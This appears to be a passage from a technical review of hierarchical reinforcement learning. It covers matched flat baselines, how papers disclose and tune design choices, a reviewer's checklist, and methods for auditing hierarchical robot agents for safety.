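Neither the option rewards nor the hierarchy helped without the other, which is good evidence in favour of hierarchy. Network size is an unlikely explanation for the gain because SOL's network was only 3% larger than the flat one. The tuning was less even, since for one task Henaff and colleagues list five settings for the flat agent with option rewards and 18 combinations for SOL. However, the hierarchical agent without option rewards did no better than the flat agents, even though they list 12 for it.

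A person chose most of these option rewards, and Henaff and colleagues say that useful ones reflect the best behaviour in some part of the task. This moves part of the task specification into the rewards. When the agent instead learned its option rewards with DIAYN, on TreasureDash and a combat task, it learned more slowly than the original SOL but reached a similar final score. Henaff and colleagues describe this version as needing no prior knowledge in the form of option rewards, though they still tuned the number of options and the scale of the learned reward.

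Their design lacks a control that gives a flat agent both the extra rewards and the exploration pattern. For example, several policies could each train on one option reward and take random turns collecting experience, while a flat policy learns the task from all of it. If that agent solved TreasureDash, finding the solution would not require a learned high-level policy.

A follow-up paper, *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026), gives some reason to expect this. Its high-level policy mixes five reward functions instead of choosing one. In NetHack, the agent learned more slowly than the alternatives at first, overtook them after about 5 billion steps and finished ahead of both SOL and a flat agent with extra rewards.

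They then tested whether the hierarchical agent did better because it planned further ahead. A flat agent improved as they raised its discount factor to 0.9995, an effective horizon of 2,000 steps. Changing the high-level policy's discount factor had little effect on the hierarchical agent. Even with a discount factor near 0.99, a horizon of about 100 steps, it beat the flat agent at 0.9995. This is strong evidence against long-term planning as the explanation.

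Matthews and colleagues suggest better exploration as the explanation instead, but they didn't test this directly with a shadow agent. They also couldn't fully tune the flat agent's extra rewards, because testing all 81 combinations with five seeds each would have taken 405 very long runs. They tried the rewards only one at a time and all together, so a better fixed mixture may exist.

### When exploration can't be the reason

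Hierarchies often also help agents that learn from a fixed dataset, even though these agents don't explore. In *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, Zhou and Kao (2025) studied the hierarchical method HIQL to find out why. On a large ant maze, HIQL succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 16% for a flat agent that learned its value estimates in a similar way.

One explanation is that distant goals give a very weak learning signal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.99$. Moving one step closer raises the value by about 0.008 when the goal is 25 steps away, but by only 0.0000004 when it is 1,000 steps away. A neural network's errors can easily hide a difference that small.

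To test this, Zhou and Kao trained a flat policy but judged its actions by whether they led towards a nearby subgoal. Its success rate was 55%, so the clearer signal accounts for roughly half of the gap. They attribute the rest to the data, because a recorded action is more likely to be a good way to reach somewhere nearby than to reach a distant goal.

They then built a flat agent that benefits from both effects. Their method, SAW, trains one policy to reach nearby goals and a second policy to imitate the first while aiming for the final goal. When training the second policy, SAW gives more weight to subgoals that bring the agent closer to the final goal. After training, only the second policy acts, and it uses no subgoals. SAW had a higher success rate than HIQL on 14 of 20 datasets, and HIQL led by at most 3 percentage points on the other six.

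This shows that an agent can get most of the benefit of HIQL's hierarchy without using a hierarchy when it acts. The designer still has to choose how far ahead the training subgoals lie. SAW also got extra tuning on one robot-arm task, where different value-learning settings raised its success rate from 32% to 72%, while HIQL's 15% came from published results.

SAW also shows how much depends on the choice of flat baseline. Jawaid reports that three flat methods fail almost completely in the giant point-mass and humanoid mazes. In the humanoid maze, HIQL succeeded 10% of the time and HiQC, the proposed hierarchical method, 33%. SAW, which is flat, reached 35% in a giant humanoid maze from the same benchmark. The two papers ran separate experiments, so the 2-point difference means little, but a flat agent can evidently compete there. Jawaid also warns against concluding that HiQC is generally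 superior, because a method without a hierarchy did better on two manipulation tasks.

Reversing the shadow test provides some evidence for a learning benefit. *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes hierarchical agents that trained on data from a flat policy, so they couldn't benefit from better exploration. They still generally outperformed flat agents, although the advantage seemed to shrink with more levels in the hierarchy.

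The strongest recent result in favour of hierarchy comes from planning. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses networks that predict the effects of actions to search for a sequence of actions that should lead to the goal. The hierarchical planner first searches over long movements with a coarse model, then over individual actions with a detailed one. The flat planner uses the same detailed model, trained on the same data.

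With a real robot arm, the hierarchical planner picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 70% of trials, while the flat planner never did. When the agent had to push a T-shaped block to a position 25 steps away, the success rate was 89% for the hierarchical planner and 84% for the flat one. At 75 steps, the rates were 61% and 17%. Flat planners with as many parameters as the hierarchical one didn't close the gap, and neither did giving the flat planner more computing time.

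These controls rule out exploration, training data and model size as causes of the gain, which makes the result convincing. The agents tested search for a plan each time they act, and the gain probably comes from that search having fewer steps. It may therefore not carry over to learned policies such as HIRO's, which don't search when they act.

Other recent comparisons favour hierarchy but change several things at once. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), a robot with a planning model placed 12 of 15 fruits correctly, against 3 of 15 for a robot without one. The robot without a planner also lacked the memory and additional reasoning that came with it. A hierarchical robot with less carefully chosen settings placed 9, though with only 15 fruits the gap between 9 and 12 could be due to chance.

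*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to a matched test. Its language-model agents did worse without the hierarchy, even though both versions had the same training data. But the flat version had to summarise its whole history with a component that the hierarchical version used for only one subtask at a time.

### A set of matched flat controls

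Each control below keeps one thing that a hierarchy provides, without a high-level policy that directs another policy.

| What to keep | Flat control | What a match with the hierarchical agent suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Goal space | One policy learns the task while another practises reaching random points in the same goal space | The designer's choice of quantities, plus practice, was enough |
| Extra rewards | One policy trains on the task reward plus the same extra rewards, with tuned weights | The rewards caused the gain |
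| Exploration pattern | Several policies take random turns, each lasting $c$ steps | Committing to one behaviour for a while was enough |
| Experience | A shadow agent trains partly on the hierarchical agent's data | The hierarchy helped to find good experience, not to learn from it |
| Multi-step rewards | One policy trains on sums of $n$ rewards, with the discount corrected | The hierarchy's training examples helped only by spanning several steps |
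| Action set | One policy chooses among the same manoeuvres or fixed skills at every step | The actions were useful, but holding them for longer wasn't |
| Networks | The flat agent has as many parameters, and separate networks where the method allows | Capacity or separation caused the gain |

Another control for exploration takes less compute because it needs no extra policies. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) describes a flat agent that occasionally picks an option at random and follows it until it ends. This helped on tasks with rare rewards and did little harm on tasks with frequent ones. Any author who credits a hierarchy with better exploration could add this baseline with ten runs per task, plus tuning.

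Adding these controls one at a time can be misleading. In the ant tasks, multi-step rewards did not help an ordinary flat agent but were part of both successful flat schemes. Removing components one at a time can also mislead. In SOL's maze, removing either the hierarchy or the option rewards lowers success from about 70% to 0, so crediting each component with the loss from its removal counts the same gain twice.

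It is therefore better to start with a flat agent that keeps as much of the hierarchical method as possible, including the goal space, extra rewards, exploration pattern and multi-step rewards. If this agent performs clearly worse than the hierarchical one after equal tuning, the high-level policy is probably contributing. If the two perform equally well, the author can remove one component at a time to find which ones the flat agent needed. With ten seeds and two tasks, comparing the hierarchical agent, an ordinary flat agent and the fully matched flat agent takes 60 runs. Removing each of the four components in turn adds 80.

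A shadow agent is worth including wherever the agent collects its own data, but its failure is harder to interpret than its success. Learning from another agent's experience is difficult because that experience may include situations the learner would never reach and omit the consequences of its own mistakes. Training a hierarchical agent on a flat agent's data helps with the interpretation. If the hierarchical agent fails on flat data while a flat agent succeeds on hierarchical data, the gain probably comes from exploration. If the hierarchical agent succeeds and the flat agent fails, the hierarchy probably makes learning easier.

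## Judging what published papers disclose

Anyone can check which design choices a hierarchical reinforcement learning paper discloses and which it tests, without rerunning the experiments. The five papers coded here, all well-known and published from 2018 to 2021, illustrate what such a check involves. They are too few to show how common good reporting is. If three papers out of five meet a standard, the 95% confidence interval for the whole field runs from about 15% to 95%, and that interval is valid only if the papers were drawn at random.

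### The coding rules

Each paper gets a mark for its goal space, its horizon, its number of options and its search budget. There are five possible marks:

- not stated: the paper gives no value for the proposed method
- stated: the paper gives the value
- justified: the authors also give a reason, even a brief one
- varied: the authors report results for at least one alternative on at least one task
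- varied on every task

A setting doesn't count if the authors varied it only in a competing method. If they searched over several values but report only the best one, the mark is "stated", because readers can't see how much the setting mattered.

Some methods lack one of these choices in its usual form, so the rules use an equivalent. If a skill-learning method has no subgoals, the quantities that determine its intrinsic reward, such as the ant's x,y position, count as its goal space. If the agent learns when to end its options, the termination penalty takes the place of the horizon. If the high-level policy outputs a vector with no preset meaning, the vector's number of dimensions takes the place of the number of options. In a goal-conditioned hierarchy, the number of dimensions is part of the goal space and gets no separate mark.

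The search budget counts as "stated" only if a paper lists the values tried for its own method. It would count as "varied" only if the paper reported results for searches of different sizes, like the expected-best curves in *Show Your Work*.

### Five papers

| Paper | Goal space | Horizon | Number of options or vector length | Search budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nachum and colleagues, HIRO | Varied on every task | Not stated | Not applicable | Not stated |
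| Riemer and colleagues, Learning Abstract Options | Not applicable | Not stated | Stated | Stated for two of four experiments |
| Sharma and colleagues, DADS | Varied on the ant | Justified | Stated | Not stated |
| Zhang and colleagues, HIDIO | Varied on every task | Varied on every task | Stated | Justified |
| Li and colleagues, HESS | Varied | Varied on one task | Not applicable | Stated |

Of the 20 cells, 17 apply. The authors at least stated the choice in 13 of these, varied it in six, and varied it on every task in three.

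All four papers with a goal space varied it in some way. None of the three papers with options or a latent vector reports results for different numbers of options or vector lengths in its own method. One likely reason is that authors test what they invented. HIRO's use of raw observations as subgoals, HIDIO's reward for recognisable options and HESS's stable representation were all contributions that their papers emphasised. A vector length of 8 was not a contribution, so it is stated briefly in an appendix.

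The marks record whether a paper ran a test, regardless of the test's quality. HIRO gets the top mark for its goal space although it tried only one alternative. A stricter coder might also object to the mark for HESS, which mostly changed how the agent learned the goal space rather than which quantities that space could contain.

Some papers from 2025 and 2026 would score well on parts of this table. Choi and colleagues varied the number and the spacing of subgoals together, and the CARL paper reports horizon sweeps on several mazes. Henaff and colleagues list the settings they searched for each kind of agent. These examples don't show that reporting has improved. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in reporting from 40% to 60% between two periods would require about 97 randomly drawn papers from each. Two people should code each paper independently, because these rules leave room for judgement.

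### Details that the marks leave out

HIRO does not report its own horizon, but its appendix gives one for SNN4HRL, a competing method that chose a new skill every 10 steps. A reader skimming for a number could easily mistake that for HIRO's.

The coding's four columns also don't cover what each policy observes, so a reviewer who checked only those columns would miss differences in how papers disclose it. Sharma and colleagues state in an appendix that their low-level policy generally doesn't receive the ant's x,y position, which they explain helps its skills work anywhere. The HIRO agent had the same restriction, but its authors disclosed it only in a later paper.

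Two choices can also change together. For the ant, Sharma and colleagues used a two-dimensional skill vector with the x-y prior and a three-dimensional one without it. If their comparison used these settings, part of the difference in how consistently the skills behaved could come from the extra dimension. They probably had a good reason for adding it, since skills that differ in more ways may need more dimensions, but readers can't separate its effect from the prior's.

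The paper's planning horizon is marked "justified" because of a single remark that rare rewards need longer plans. When the reward was frequent, the agent planned one skill at a time and held it for 10 steps. When the reward was rare, it planned four skills of 25 steps each, so its plans covered 100 steps instead of 10. This is sensible, but somebody had to know whether the reward would be frequent or rare before setting the horizon.

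Riemer and colleagues provide unusually good data on how many of its options an agent uses. They trained one agent on 21 Atari games at once and published how often it used each option. Their two-level baseline had 16 options, while their three-level agent had three options at each of its two upper levels, giving nine combinations.

A simple way to count the options in use is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

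where $p_i$ is the share of time the agent spends in option $i$. Four options with equal shares give 4, and the result falls towards 1 as a single option takes over. With the published shares, the baseline comes to about 5.6 and the three-level agent to about 6.6. So the baseline had nearly twice as many options on paper and slightly fewer in practice. Each figure comes from one training run, the one with median performance, so the small gap between them means little. But the baseline's extra options, meant to keep the comparison fair, were a weaker safeguard than they seemed.

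### Counting HIDIO's search

Zhang and colleagues have the most complete search record of the five. They list the values they tried for every method, and they picked the configuration with the largest area under the success curve across three seeds. They compared HIDIO with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard flat algorithm, with SAC repeating each action for three steps, with HIRO, and with HiPPO, a hierarchical method whose sub-policies run for random lengths of time. If they ran every combination, the number of configurations was:

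| Method | Robot-arm tasks | Wheeled-robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 24 | 24 |
| SAC with repeated actions | 4 | 4 |
| HIDIO | 12 | 4 |
| HIRO | 54 | 54 |
| HiPPO | 72 | 96 |

They write that they searched more widely for HIRO and HiPPO to make the comparison fair, and the counts support this. They also tuned on only one task of each kind and reused those settings on the other, so the results on the second task are less exposed to overfitting from the search.

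But the table leaves out some of the variants tried for HIDIO. The paper tests six kinds of input for the network that recognises options, each with two ways of discounting the low-level policy's rewards. It runs these 12 variants on all four tasks and includes the best three inputs in the comparison with other methods. If each variant was tuned separately, HIDIO had up to 144 configurations on the arm tasks, twice as many as HiPPO. If the settings were tuned once and reused, the total is far smaller. The paper doesn't specify which.

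This probably doesn't change the main result, because all three versions of HIDIO did clearly better than every other method on three of the four tasks. Selection matters more when only the best variant wins, or when it wins narrowly. A reviewer should still count the variants in the ablation section as part of the search when the authors use those results to choose what enters the main comparison.

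HIRO's paper is harder to assess on this point. The caption of its main table mentions extensive hyperparameter searches for the competing methods. The appendix describes trying three batch sizes and two kinds of reward for SNN4HRL, but for VIME, a flat exploration method, it reports the default settings of the official code, so a reader can't tell what search was done for VIME.

### Baselines without their design choices

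A published method can perform much worse when other authors rerun it, because the rerun omits some of the guidance that made the method work. Two comparisons among these five papers show how this happens.

The original version of HIRO left velocities out of the goal space and set a different limit for each kind of quantity. When Zhang and colleagues ran HIRO as a baseline, they let subgoals cover nearly the whole observation, including velocities, with a limit of ±2 in every dimension. They searched over HIRO's horizon, noise and memory size but list no alternatives to this goal space. Their choice could explain part of HIRO's poor performance on their tasks, because such agents are sensitive to their goal spaces.

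Zhang and colleagues' choice is defensible. The HIRO paper presented the method as one that works "without any manual design of goal spaces, primitives, or controllable dimensions", and they relied on that description. Their experiment tests that claim fairly, but it is a less fair test of how well HIRO can perform when someone sets it up as carefully as in the original paper.

DADS relied on the x-y prior in its ant benchmarks. Li and colleagues ran it without that prior, using the whole observation, as a baseline for HESS. Its success rate was zero on every task, so they left it out of their plots. Removing the prior was legitimate because they were comparing methods that receive no predefined subgoal space. They also explain that the DADS paper had already shown less consistent skills without the prior. But someone who read only that DADS scored zero would get a misleading impression of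 the published method.

In both cases, running the baseline twice would solve the problem, once with the original paper's design choices adapted to the new task and once without them. The difference between the two results would also measure how much the baseline depended on those choices.

Tasks with the same name can also differ between papers. In HIRO's version of Ant Maze, the agent trained with targets all over the maze and received a reward at every step for being close to the current one. It succeeded if the ant finished within 5 units of a target 16 units from its starting point. In HESS's version, the maze is smaller, the target stays in one place 8 units from the start, and the ant has to come within 1.5 units of it and earns a reward only for arriving. In their HESS paper, Li and colleagues describe these changes and point out that they make exploration harder. Even with that disclosure,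 a success rate from one paper can't be compared directly with those in the other.

### What a conference checklist lets through

NeurIPS, the machine learning conference where HIRO and Learning Abstract Options appeared, now requires authors to submit a checklist with each paper. In the 2025 version, authors answer each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. An honest "no" is not in itself a reason for rejection.

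Suppose the designers of the tray-carrying robot submit a paper. They chose x,y subgoals and a horizon of 10, used 200 runs to tune the hierarchical agent, and ran the flat one with default settings. They could truthfully answer "yes" to all of these:

| Subject of the question | What supports a "yes" | What may remain untested |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the claims match the results | The agent does find the doorway without being told to | Whether it would do so with another goal space |
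| Limitations | A paragraph explains that all experiments took place in simulation | Whether the goal space can express a level tray |
| Information needed to reproduce the results | The paper gives the goal map, horizon and network sizes | Whether other values work |
| Access to code | The authors release it | Whether the hierarchy caused the gain |
| Training settings and how the authors chose them | "We used a horizon of 10, following earlier work" | Whether 10 is better than 1 or 50 |
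| Error bars | The plots show the spread over ten seeds | How much results vary between configurations |
| Computing resources | The paper gives the processor time for each run | How the authors divided their tuning between the two agents |

NeurIPS designed the checklist for every kind of machine learning paper, so this isn't a fault in it. Its questions mostly concern whether readers can understand and repeat an experiment. Repeating the robot's experiment exactly would reproduce the result with the same design choices, without testing those choices.

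Full answers to two of the questions could reveal more. One covers how authors chose the training settings, so a complete answer would describe the 200 tuning runs and the lack of tuning for the flat agent. The other covers computing resources. In its guidance, NeurIPS asks authors to disclose whether the whole project, including preliminary and failed experiments, took more computation than the reported experiments. That would show that a search took place, though a single total wouldn't show which method benefited.

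The question about claims depends heavily on their wording. Sharma and colleagues write in their introduction that the skills "do not require any supervision to learn". This is true of the algorithm, which also learned skills for the ant without the x-y prior. They clearly disclose that the ant benchmarks used this prior, but they do so several pages later, where a reader who stops at the introduction would miss it.

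Error bars can also be correct but leave out the bias from reporting only the best score. HIRO's main table reports the best policy from 10 million steps of training, with a standard error over ten trials. HIRO tested the agent on 50 episodes every 50,000 steps, so each run had about 200 chances to produce its best score. On Ant Fall, where the success rate was 0.66, a single test has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the last 20 versions of the agent were equally good, taking the best score among them in each run would add about 12 points on average through luck alone. Averaging over more seeds wouldn't remove this bias, because it pushes every run's score upward. The bias is far too small to explain why most competing methods scored close to zero, but it could change the ranking of two similar agents.

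The table's caption gives ten trials for every method, but the appendix gives five for VIME. The ten SNN4HRL results come from five sets of skills, with two high-level policies trained on each. They are not fully independent, since a bad set of skills would hurt both policies trained on it.

ICLR, the conference that published HESS, encourages authors to include a reproducibility statement. Li and colleagues' statement is two sentences long and refers readers to the code and to the appendices on environments and implementation, which helps anyone who wants to rerun HESS. Li and colleagues varied the horizon on only one task, which they report in the main text but not in the statement.

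A conference could fill most of these gaps by asking anyone who submits a paper on hierarchical agents where it reports results for an alternative to each part of the hierarchy that a person set. "We tested none" would be an acceptable answer. It would take a minute to write and would save reviewers from searching the appendix for experiments that were not run.

### A reviewer's list

These questions assume that a paper claims its learned hierarchy outperforms other methods. They are ordered by how damaging a bad answer would be, starting with the most damaging. If the paper claims only that its agent works on certain tasks, the first question matters much less.

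1. **Did a flat agent get the same help?** It should have the same goal space, extra rewards and exploration pattern where possible. Without this comparison, the gain may have nothing to do with the hierarchy.
2. **How many configurations did each method get?** Count the variants in the ablations if the authors used them to pick the final method. A large imbalance in favour of the new method can produce a gain by itself.
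3. **What happens with a different goal space?** Look for at least one alternative, and for a task where the chosen quantities are not the obvious ones. If there is neither, read "learns its own subgoals" as "learns to choose points in a space that we supplied".
4. **Did the baselines keep their own design choices?** Check their goal spaces, priors and horizons against the original papers. A baseline that scores zero deserves particular attention.
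5. **Do the final scores come from new seeds, with enough runs?** Scores from the tuning runs or from the best checkpoint are too high. With three to five seeds, only large differences are convincing.
6. **Did the authors test the horizon, including a value of 1?** The range should span at least a factor of ten, with the discount adjusted to match. A missing value is worse than an untested one, because nobody can repeat the experiment without guessing.
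7. **Did they test the number of options, including a single one?** They should also report how often the agent used each option. For a latent vector, look for results at several lengths.
8. **On how many kinds of task did they vary these settings?** A sweep on one maze gives little information about a robot arm.
9. **Is the task the same as in the work it is compared with?** Compare the reward, the starting positions, the targets and the distance that counts as success. This moves to the top of the list if the authors copied the baseline's scores from another paper.
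10. **Do the paper and the code agree?** Look up the goal map, its limits and the inputs of each policy in both. Small disagreements are common and often harmless, but they show how far to trust the rest of the record.

A reviewer with little time should start with the first three questions. The answers are usually in the baseline descriptions, the hyperparameter appendix and the ablation section. When an answer is missing, it's better to ask the authors than to assume the worst, since many have the numbers in their logs and didn't think to include them.

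## Auditing a hierarchical agent for safety-relevant use

While a reviewer checks whether a paper's results support its claims, an auditor who has to approve a hierarchical agent for use around people or in a power grid needs to know whether it could cause harm. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to that risk.

Harm may not be noticeable in an agent's average return because it can be rare. If a robot hits somebody on one trip in a thousand and the task reward includes a penalty of 100 for doing so, the collisions lower its average return by 0.1, which would be too small to notice among the differences between training runs. The reward may also omit the harm altogether, in which case a dangerous agent and a careful one can have the same return.

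In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) trained a simulated ant to walk through a C-shaped maze, with a cost of 1 for every step it spent too close to a wall. Three hierarchical methods all succeeded about 90% of the time. The paper's own method, ITES, steers both levels away from danger. It reduced cost violations by 42%, a difference that success rates alone would not show.

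Low costs can mislead too. CUP, a flat method, had an average cost of 6.8 in the same maze, compared with 15.2 for ITES, because its ant stayed put and never reached the goal. Papers therefore need to report success rates alongside safety figures.

### A robot that passes a person

Suppose the robot with the tray gets a faster motor and can cover one metre per half-second step. It still starts at (2, 2), with x,y subgoals and a horizon of 10 steps, and its high-level policy still chooses the doorway at (6, 2) as the first subgoal. A person, whose position the robot can sense, is standing at (4, 2.7). The robot and the person each have a radius of 0.25 metres.

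The robot could drive straight to the doorway at 2 metres per second, passing 20 centimetres from the person, then arrive at step 4 and wait. Or it could go round through (4, 0.5) at 1 metre per second, stay about 1.3 metres from the person and arrive at step 10.

The fast and careful routes both end in the doorway with a final intrinsic reward of 0 and a summed task reward of −10. The high-level policy gets practically the same transition from both, so it can't learn to choose the careful one. The low-level policy gets intrinsic reward at every step, and this favors the fast route. The fast route's rewards are −3, −2, −1 and then zeros, for a total of −6, while the careful route totals about −20. Training therefore pushes the robot to pass the person at full speed.

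The obvious remedy is a penalty in the task reward, say 7 points for passing within a metre of someone. Only the high-level policy receives it, and whether it works depends on the horizon. At $c = 10$, driving straight takes 10 steps and incurs the penalty, for a return of −17 without discounting. Going round requires two subgoals and therefore 20 steps, for a return of −20, so the robot still drives past the person. At $c = 5$, the straight route scores −12 and the detour −10, so the robot goes round. However, the shorter horizon requires twice as many high-level decisions, and the robot still drives at 2 metres per second.

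The designer could add speed to the goal space, so that the high-level policy can set a target of 1 metre per second. If a metre and a metre per second count equally, driving straight at full speed still scores better (−13.8) than driving straight at the target speed (−16). Doubling the weight on speed reverses the order, with −22.7 for full speed and −18 for the target speed. Even then, a robot that takes one fast step and drives slowly for the rest scores better, at −17.1, because a target in the goal space is a preference and not a limit. That robot also still passes within 20 centimetres. Adding speed also gives the high-level policy an extra dimension to learn and the designer a weight to tune.

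A clearance dimension needs more care. If it measures the current gap to the nearest person, and the high-level policy sets a target of 1.6 metres, the gap the robot will have at the doorway, the straight route at full speed still scores better than the detour (−6.9 against −9.0), because the gap is small for only a moment and hardly affects the total. A better choice is the smallest gap since the subgoal began, with a reward that penalises only shortfalls. With a requested minimum of 1.2 metres, the straight route scores −13.7 and the detour −8.9. But the robot then has to store the smallest gap, and the dimension is useless in an empty room. In the experiments of Dwiel and colleagues, one useless dimension was enough to ruin the performance of the two-level robot arm.

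A low-level constraint instead overrides any command that would bring the robot within a metre of a person, whatever the rewards are. But if the low-level policy has only learned to drive straight at its subgoal, the robot will stop about 3.3 metres short of the doorway and stay there.

### What a constraint costs in practice

*OASIS* (Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with a simulated robot whose top speed is 1.05 metres per second. A learned high-level policy picks an x,y subgoal up to 1.35 metres away and keeps it for up to 0.4 seconds. A controller then plans the robot's motion 1.5 seconds ahead. Every version forbids planned positions that overlap an obstacle, and some add a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle.

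The table compares two versions that are otherwise alike, over 500 episodes with fixed and moving obstacles.

| Measure | With the added constraint | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 77.4% | 68.8% |
| Collided or left the area | 19.2% | 30.8% |
| Ran out of time | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| Travel time when successful | 10.0 s | 9.2 s |
| Controller's computing time per step | 36 ms | 5 ms |

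The constraint was worth having here. Its extra computing time fits within the controller's 100 milliseconds per step, and the robot had fewer collisions, though its trips were slower and it timed out more often. The benefit varied a lot. The constraint raised success from 51% to 77% with noisy sensors, but success was 60% either way with six moving obstacles. For a controller that headed straight for the final goal among seven moving obstacles, the constraint lowered success from 49% to 43%.

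The constrained robot still crashed or left the area in almost a fifth of episodes. Hajizadeh and colleagues enforce the barrier condition strictly only for the current step and relax it for the rest, because the controller might otherwise find no permitted action. The controller also predicts that obstacles will keep moving at a constant velocity. An auditor should therefore ask what a constraint covers and when the software may relax it.

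*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) describes a low-level controller that adjusts every action to keep each robot a safe distance from a fixed number of its nearest neighbours. The record of design choices should include both that number and the safe distance.

### Writing a reward for each level

The tray robot's low-level policy drives dangerously because its reward contains only distance. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, address this kind of problem by adding a separate reward at each level. A person describes the desired behaviour in ordinary language, and a language model, GPT-4o, turns the description into code for two functions:

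$$\tilde r_H(o^-, s, o) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tilde r_L(s, o, a)$$

The high-level reward depends on the previous option $o^-$, the state and the new option $o$, so it can express a rule about the order of subtasks. The low-level reward depends on the state, the current option and the action, so it can express a rule about how to carry out a particular subtask. A flat reward $\tilde r(s, a)$ doesn't depend on the option, so it can't express "pick up a different kind of object from last time" unless the state records the last object.

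They tested this in three simulated tasks. The table gives the share of trained agents that followed each rule as well as possible.

| Rule | Task reward only | Added flat reward | Added reward at each level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue: avoid hazardous zones while carrying supplies | 0% | 62.5% | 76.9% |
| Rescue: deliver all of one type before starting another | 20% | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| Household: avoid a stool when fetching or delivering an egg | 0% | 0% | 75% |
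| Household: alternate between types of object | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Kitchen: chop ingredients in a given order | 0% | 10% | 92.9% |

None of the agents trained on the task reward alone fully followed either avoidance rule. In the household task, the flat reward worsened the average score for avoiding the stool from −23.4 to −35.2. The language model had applied the penalty only when the agent picked up or put down the egg, so the agent had no incentive to avoid the stool on the way.

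These results support the idea, but the percentages leave out agents that failed the task. In the rescue task, the language model wrote 24 rewards, and only 13 produced agents that completed the task. Of those 13 agents, 10 (76.9%) fully followed the safety rule. People who watched videos of the agents rated safety similarly for flat and hierarchical rewards, but they rated the order of deliveries much higher for hierarchical rewards (4.76 out of 5) than for flat ones (2.42).

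The main benefit for an auditor is that people can again read some of the designer's guidance, so the auditor can compare the written rule with the reward code line by line. But a person still chose the subtasks, and a danger that nobody wrote down is still missing from both rewards.

### The audit, step by step

1. State the safety claim.
2. Obtain the record of design choices, the code, the search logs and the discarded runs.
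3. Link each choice to the behaviours it rules out or encourages.
4. Change the choices that matter most, and retrain where this is affordable.
5. Test each level alone and then both together, using safety measures.
6. Decide which later changes will require a new audit.

A safety claim has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. "The robot is safe around people" is too vague, but a test could disprove "With up to three people in the room, the robot passes within a metre of someone at more than 0.5 metres per second on fewer than one trip in 1,000." Supporting that claim with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent trips with no such pass.

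Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, show how a claim can hold in one set of tests and fail in another. They adapted AMLAS, an assurance procedure for machine learning, to reinforcement learning and tried it on a simulated delivery vehicle with a flat policy. The vehicle had to reach its goal on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones and hit the obstacle on at most 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it reached its goal 60.2% of the time, averaged 15.9 steps in unsafe zones and hit the obstacle 7.6% of the time.

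A separate team then ran tests that the developers hadn't seen. When the vehicle started close to the obstacle, it succeeded 57.6% of the time and averaged 23.5 steps in unsafe zones. Imrie and colleagues concluded that it needed more work.

An auditor could have raised several objections earlier. The limit of 20 unsafe steps applies to each mission, but the developers compared it with an average of 16, which two missions with 0 and 32 unsafe steps would also produce. The success rate of 60.2% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 60%. The formal version of the claims also swaps the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so as printed it requires a collision probability of at least 60%. The published results fit the intended version, so the swap is probably a slip in the text, but it is a good reason to check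 the code as well as the report.

Records serve a different purpose in an audit than in a review, because a discarded run shows an auditor what the training method can produce. If one abandoned version of the tray robot learned to drive through doorways at full speed, retraining the final version with another seed might bring that behaviour back. Imrie and colleagues recommend a development log that includes the reward function. For a hierarchical agent, the log should include the reward functions at both levels.

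**Linking choices to behaviour** takes some thought but no computing. For the tray robot, part of the result might look like this:

| Choice | What it rules out | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| x,y goal space | Asking for a level tray, a low speed or a wide gap | Fast driving in straight lines |
| Horizon of 10 steps | Choosing a new destination within 5 seconds | Passing close when a detour needs a second subgoal |
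| Low-level policy doesn't observe people | Going round someone who steps into its path | Driving as if the room were empty |
| Low-level policy doesn't observe x,y, as in HIRO | Slowing down at a known blind corner | The same driving everywhere |

An audit should also list the state features that matter for safety. In ITES, a learned model predicts where the agent's actions will lead, and a second model judges whether the predicted state is safe. The second model receives that state only after it passes through the goal map $\phi$. If $\phi$ keeps only position, the second model can't flag a dangerous speed, even when the first model predicts it. Gorbov and colleagues acknowledge that a person has to design this map for each task.

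**Retraining** should concentrate on choices that the table links to the claimed harm. Testing two alternatives for each of three choices, with ten seeds each, takes 60 runs plus 10 for the original design. The auditor should look at the worst runs as well as the average, because a company may deploy the agent from only one run. ITES's average cost of 15.2 is well under the maze's limit of 25, but the standard deviation across five seeds is 17.3, so some runs may have exceeded the limit. The deployed agent also needs its own tests, because retraining only shows what kind of agents the method tends to produce.

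Testing the levels separately helps locate a problem. To test the low-level policy, the auditor supplies subgoals from the whole permitted range, including those the high-level policy rarely picks. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (2025) defines a property that the auditor can measure. A subgoal is $(1-\epsilon)$-controllable if, at some step before the time limit, the policy achieves it with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. This measures only whether the robot reaches the subgoal, so the auditor should also record the robot's speed and its smallest distance from a person.

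To test the high-level policy, the auditor can replace the low-level policy with an idealised one that always reaches its subgoal safely. If the agent still behaves dangerously, the subgoals are at fault. Two levels that are each safe can also fail in combination, for example when a subgoal was sensible when it was set but is now out of date. For these reasons, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring success at each level and tracking the age of the current subgoal.

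Gorbov and colleagues ran a similar comparison by removing ITES's safety terms from one level at a time. High-level safety greatly reduced the cost, and adding low-level safety made it even lower and less variable. Without low-level safety, the ant could still break the rules on its way to a safe subgoal.

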